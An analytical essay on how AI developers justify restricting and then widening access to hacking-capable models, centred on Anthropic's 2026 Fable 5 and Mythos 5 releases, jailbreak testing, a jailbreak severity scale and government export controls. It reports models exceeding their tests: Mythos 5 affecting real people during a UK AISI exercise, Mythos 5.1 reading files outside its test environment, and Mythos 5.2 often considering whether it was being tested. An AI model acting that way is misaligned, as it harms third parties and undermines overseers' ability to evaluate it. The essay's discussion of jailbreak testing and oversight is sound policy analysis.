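Jones also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from everyday harms such as copyright theft, and that citizens no longer know what to believe. If so, exaggerated warnings make it harder for anyone, including campaigners who dislike the companies, to draw attention to a real problem.

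A company has too little reason to be careful with its warnings when others bear most of the loss of trust from false alarms. Suppose a false alarm destroys 5 units of trust in total, but the company that raised it loses only 1. With L = 100 and C = 1, the company would restrict a model at a 2% chance of harm, although the right threshold counting everyone's losses would be 5.7%. Favourable publicity reduces what the company loses by warning, which makes it even more willing to warn.

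But a company also escapes most of the harm if it stays silent and the danger is real. If it suffers only a tenth of the loss, its threshold rises to 18%, and it would release models it should restrict. Self-interest can therefore produce too many warnings or too few, depending on which harms fall on other people.

Independent researchers are in a worse position, because they can lose credibility over warnings that other people gave. Jones's complaint that Coxon offered no evidence is a fair reason to doubt Coxon's claim, but what Bill Gates once said about spam is irrelevant to that claim.

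## What a developer must show when it widens access

When a developer warns about releasing a model and later releases it or a similar one, people will ask what changed. In April 2026, Anthropic said that it needed better safeguards before the public could have models like Claude Mythos Preview. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic found the new model modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so it could not argue that the danger had shrunk and instead based its case for a public release on the safeguards.

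### What Anthropic said, from April to June

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position on safeguards |
|---|---|
| 7 April | It must make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and will try new ones on an Opus model first |
| 22 May | No company has safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and possible severe harm |
| 28 May | It is making "swift progress" and expects to offer Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks |
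| 2 June | Neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer has yet developed the safeguards it needs |
| 9 June | Its safeguards are "robust enough for a general release" |
| 12 June | Its safeguards make the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had found no existing safeguards sufficient. The timing also suited the company. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* reported that it had filed confidential papers for a share sale just over a week before the launch. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it felt "more confident" in its safeguards.

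Anthropic said it would release models of this class to the public once it had the safeguards, and it never promised to withhold them permanently, so its statements, read literally, do not amount to a reversal. It gave nearly two weeks' notice of the release when it launched Claude Opus 4.8, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that notice on 28 May.

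The statement of 2 June is harder to defend. Testers were attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and Anthropic later said it had doubled the number of staff working on them in the preceding month. A company can honestly say it has yet to develop a safeguard while still testing one, but anyone who read only the June post would have expected to wait much longer than a week.

Anthropic also changed what the safeguards had to achieve. Its launch post recalled promising safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse", but said that probably nobody could rule out universal jailbreaks. Anthropic now aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before people used them widely. Three days later it compared Fable's risks with those of other companies' models. Safeguards can make misuse costly without reliably preventing it, and a model can be no riskier than its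 competitors when all of them are dangerous. Anthropic had good reasons to give up on perfect prevention, but it had set no threshold in April, so it alone decided how much protection was enough.

### How the safeguards work

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When a classifier triggers, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. That average is a poor guide to how often it happens to specialists, because the company sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

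Those biology limits went further than the April announcement, which was mainly about hacking. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because its new models could do more real scientific work and it worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the classifiers also stop many harmless requests. The company deliberately blocks a band of probably safe requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that a user who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only this band and not the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. It said this change hurt it somewhat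 with customers.

When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests. The company also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent harmful requests, plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, this partner tested only single requests, and a patient attacker would send many.

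Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is only limited evidence that a safeguard is strong. Suppose people as skilled as the testers would need 2,000 hours on average to find one. They would still have a 61% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours (e^−0.5), yet fifty attackers working full time could put in 2,000 hours in a week. If the average were 20,000 hours, the chance would be 95%. The result therefore makes a very weak safeguard unlikely but does not distinguish well between a fairly strong safeguard and an excellent one.

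AISI was more successful and made progress towards a universal jailbreak during what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this in its launch post. In the system card, it described breaking the hacking safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". But it launched the model before AISI could show how far a longer attempt would get.

Outsiders could not repeat all of the company's own tests either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that some headline results depend on internal methods or on versions of the model that the public cannot use. It adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how it compared models.

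### The limits that users could not see

Anthropic also limited how much Fable 5 would help people build advanced AI models, and at first it did not tell them when it was doing so. It disclosed the practice in the 319-page system card and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers found the passage within hours of the launch.

Anthropic hid its limits on work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Some accounts said that it hid its response to suspected distillation, but in the original system card Anthropic listed distillation, along with cybersecurity and biology, among the areas where users would see a notice.

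Reports also differ on how the limits worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes a silent switch to a weaker model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, says Fable 5 itself kept answering but gave deliberately weakened help. Anthropic's list of corrections to the system card supports Goldman's account, because it presents the switch to an Opus model as part of the new arrangement.

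On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic conceded that "we made the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8. It kept the limits, saying that other developers might use Fable 5 to build equally dangerous models without equal safeguards. It also mentioned protecting the American lead in AI chips. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, so the limits also protected its business.

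Jeremy Howard, who had partly defended OpenAI's caution in 2019, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own research while holding others back. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the episode strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

Secrecy can make a safeguard harder to evade, because an attacker who sees no notice does not know which wording triggered it. But it also makes outside testing unreliable. A researcher measuring Fable 5's skill at AI development would have recorded the weakened answers as the model's best. Users who know that a company secretly degrades some answers also have reason to wonder about the rest. For a company asking people to trust its safeguards, the secrecy was a serious mistake, even though it affected only 0.03% of traffic.

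### The executive order and the export controls

President Trump signed an executive order on new AI models on 2 June, a week before the launch of Fable 5. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

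An order from Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary screening scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The section of the order that sets up the scheme cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for new models. Because the tests are classified, the public cannot see what level of ability brings a model under the scheme.

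Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power to order that all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, be barred from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had to shut down both models.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Officials gave Anthropic no details in the letter and published little about their reasoning. Still, there is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had said that a model of this class could cause severe harm without strong safeguards, a serious company had found a way past Fable 5's, and officials could restore access later if the problem turned out to be small.

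Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. After more testing, it reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic warned that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way, developers could hardly release any new model.

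Anthropic made these comparisons itself, though it did so while reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. If they are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But it showed that the safeguards could fail in a way Anthropic had not anticipated, and a more harmful failure might have followed.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI had examined the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong".

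Anthropic also committed to give government officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing for joint research. Some of this extended existing cooperation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Such an approval is hard to tell apart from the licence that Trump's order had ruled out. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that in a letter to the company Lutnick also described an agreement to look for security risks proactively and report malicious activity.

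### Did the April warning set the government's standard?

If the government took its standard from Anthropic's warning, it would have reasoned that the model was safe to release only as long as the safeguards held. Its reaction to the jailbreak fits this reasoning, and so does its different treatment of GPT-5.5. That model stayed available even though, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same flaws. OpenAI had not presented GPT-5.5 as needing exceptional safeguards before the public could use it.

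The scope of the order suggests that officials worried about which countries could use the models as well as whether the safeguards worked. The order also covered Mythos 5, from which Anthropic had removed the hacking safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 revealed nothing new about that model. It barred only foreigners, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The earlier conflict over military use of Claude may also have made officials less patient.

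OpenAI soon faced similar treatment. On 26 June it gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked for a staggered release. OpenAI said this should not become the normal process. The government did not need a warning like Anthropic's to ask for a restriction, though that warning may have brought Anthropic's own models under scrutiny first.

No public document shows what standard officials applied on 12 June, and Anthropic had not yet stated its own precisely. The Center for AI Safety describes finding flaws as a use that the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic considered the reported requests borderline, because defenders do such work every day. Outsiders could not judge which description was right until early July, when Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5 should and should not do. The government had already lifted the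 controls by then.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In that list, Anthropic divides security work into four groups. Fable 5 should always refuse the most harmful work, such as writing ransomware. For now, it should also refuse high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as building exploits. It should allow much of the lower-risk work and all ordinary defence. Searching for flaws falls into different groups depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaws.

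Anthropic also published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Testers score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise the level if the score seems to underestimate the danger, but may not lower it.

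A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June jailbreak probably belongs at that level. The basic idea is sound, even though a company that designs a scale after a dispute will naturally design one that supports its side. The scale considers the marginal risk of a safeguard's failure, much as supporters of open weights consider the marginal risk of a model's release.

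It also has the same weakness. Anthropic illustrates the scale with the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would score high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. As open models improve, a developer can therefore report milder jailbreaks without strengthening its safeguards. A scale like this measures only the danger that one failure adds, so someone still has to track how dangerous the widely available tools have become.

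### Outside tests of later models

AISI kept testing Mythos 5 after its release and published a critical report on 4 August. It had asked the model to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the hacking safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 attempts Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's automated pre-launch assessment had found a low level of such misbehaviour. An outside laboratory that sets up the task differently can find problems that a developer's own tests miss.

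Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, reportedly without giving it to AISI first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations got access, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

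No evidence has emerged that Anthropic was punishing AISI, though some people may suspect it because the move came only four weeks after the critical report. In October the company published its analysis of the incident alongside one on AISI's website. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes the British government as saying that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

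Outsiders did test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported that a partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, an incident the company rated low in severity. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called AISI's exclusion a "worrying precedent" because he thinks the institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A developer that can choose its testers for each release can leave out the one most likely to find a problem, and outsiders may never learn whether it did.

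AISI got early access again for the next model, Mythos 5.2, and describes testing a pre-release version in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). METR also examined the model's capabilities, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). AISI found that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so good results are weaker evidence than they used to be, even when the testers are independent.

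### Access by application

Developers can also widen access by admitting more people to the unrestricted version. OpenAI was planning to do this before Anthropic announced its own restriction. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of that announcement that OpenAI would release a similar model only through its existing trusted access programme. OpenAI also expected the vetted users who received GPT-5.4-Cyber to attack the model's safeguards and look for weaknesses before any broader release, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

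Anthropic moved from choosing partners towards taking applications. On 2 June, when it had invited about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools. It also planned a separate programme that would give biologists a model without the biology safeguards but with the hacking safeguards. On 6 October it opened an expanded programme for security professionals, with three tiers of access depending on their work, and moved the original partners into a tier called Specialized Access.

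Any security team can now apply, which answers part of OpenAI's complaint that a company should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. But Anthropic now has to show that it judges applicants correctly. Outsiders can attack a classifier and report whether it withstands the attack, but they can hardly check a company's decisions about thousands of applicants. They would need to know how many applicants the company rejected and how many approved users it later caught misusing the model. Those figures would still leave out any misuse the company failed to notice.

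### What makes a withheld claim checkable

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

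The public knows even less about these weaknesses than it knew about Mythos Preview in April, but it has better reason to believe they exist. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. A briefing is weaker evidence than the agency's own test would be. But the agency has no commercial stake in AI models, and a false confirmation would badly damage its standing with the people it advises.

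The claim itself was also easier to confirm, because a few experts who see the details can check in private whether a mathematical attack works. Confirming Anthropic's claim in April that its model was far better at hacking than earlier ones required many comparisons, including tests that nobody had built yet. The two companies have also acted on their findings by bringing forward their switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether they keep to that date.

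| Withheld or restricted | Who could check | What outsiders still had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws found by Mythos Preview | Anyone, once Anthropic publishes the documents behind its hashes | Whether the flaws not yet published are real and serious |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | AISI and the partners | How the model would do against defended networks |
| Fable 5's blocked abilities | AISI, CAISI, paid testers and any user who tries | How much work a universal jailbreak would take |
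| The cryptographic weaknesses | The US government and, through its briefing, the British agency | Which algorithms are weak and how urgent the problem is |

Anthropic's hashes work without a trusted official, and developers could use the same technique for release decisions. A company that cannot publish its pass mark, perhaps because the test questions would help attackers, could publish a hash of the document that sets the mark before testing begins, then reveal the document afterwards. Outsiders would then know that the company had not lowered the mark after seeing the results. If Anthropic had done this in April, the dispute over whether it reversed itself in June would have been much easier to settle.

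Widening access is harder to justify than restricting it. One good demonstration can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but failed attacks cannot prove that its safeguards will hold. A developer can still state in advance how much effort the safeguards must withstand, let independent testers spend that much effort attacking them, and publish the results. It also needs to state what kind of failure would make it withdraw the model. Anthropic had not done so for Fable 5 when the government decided, three days after launch, that the model had to be withdrawn.
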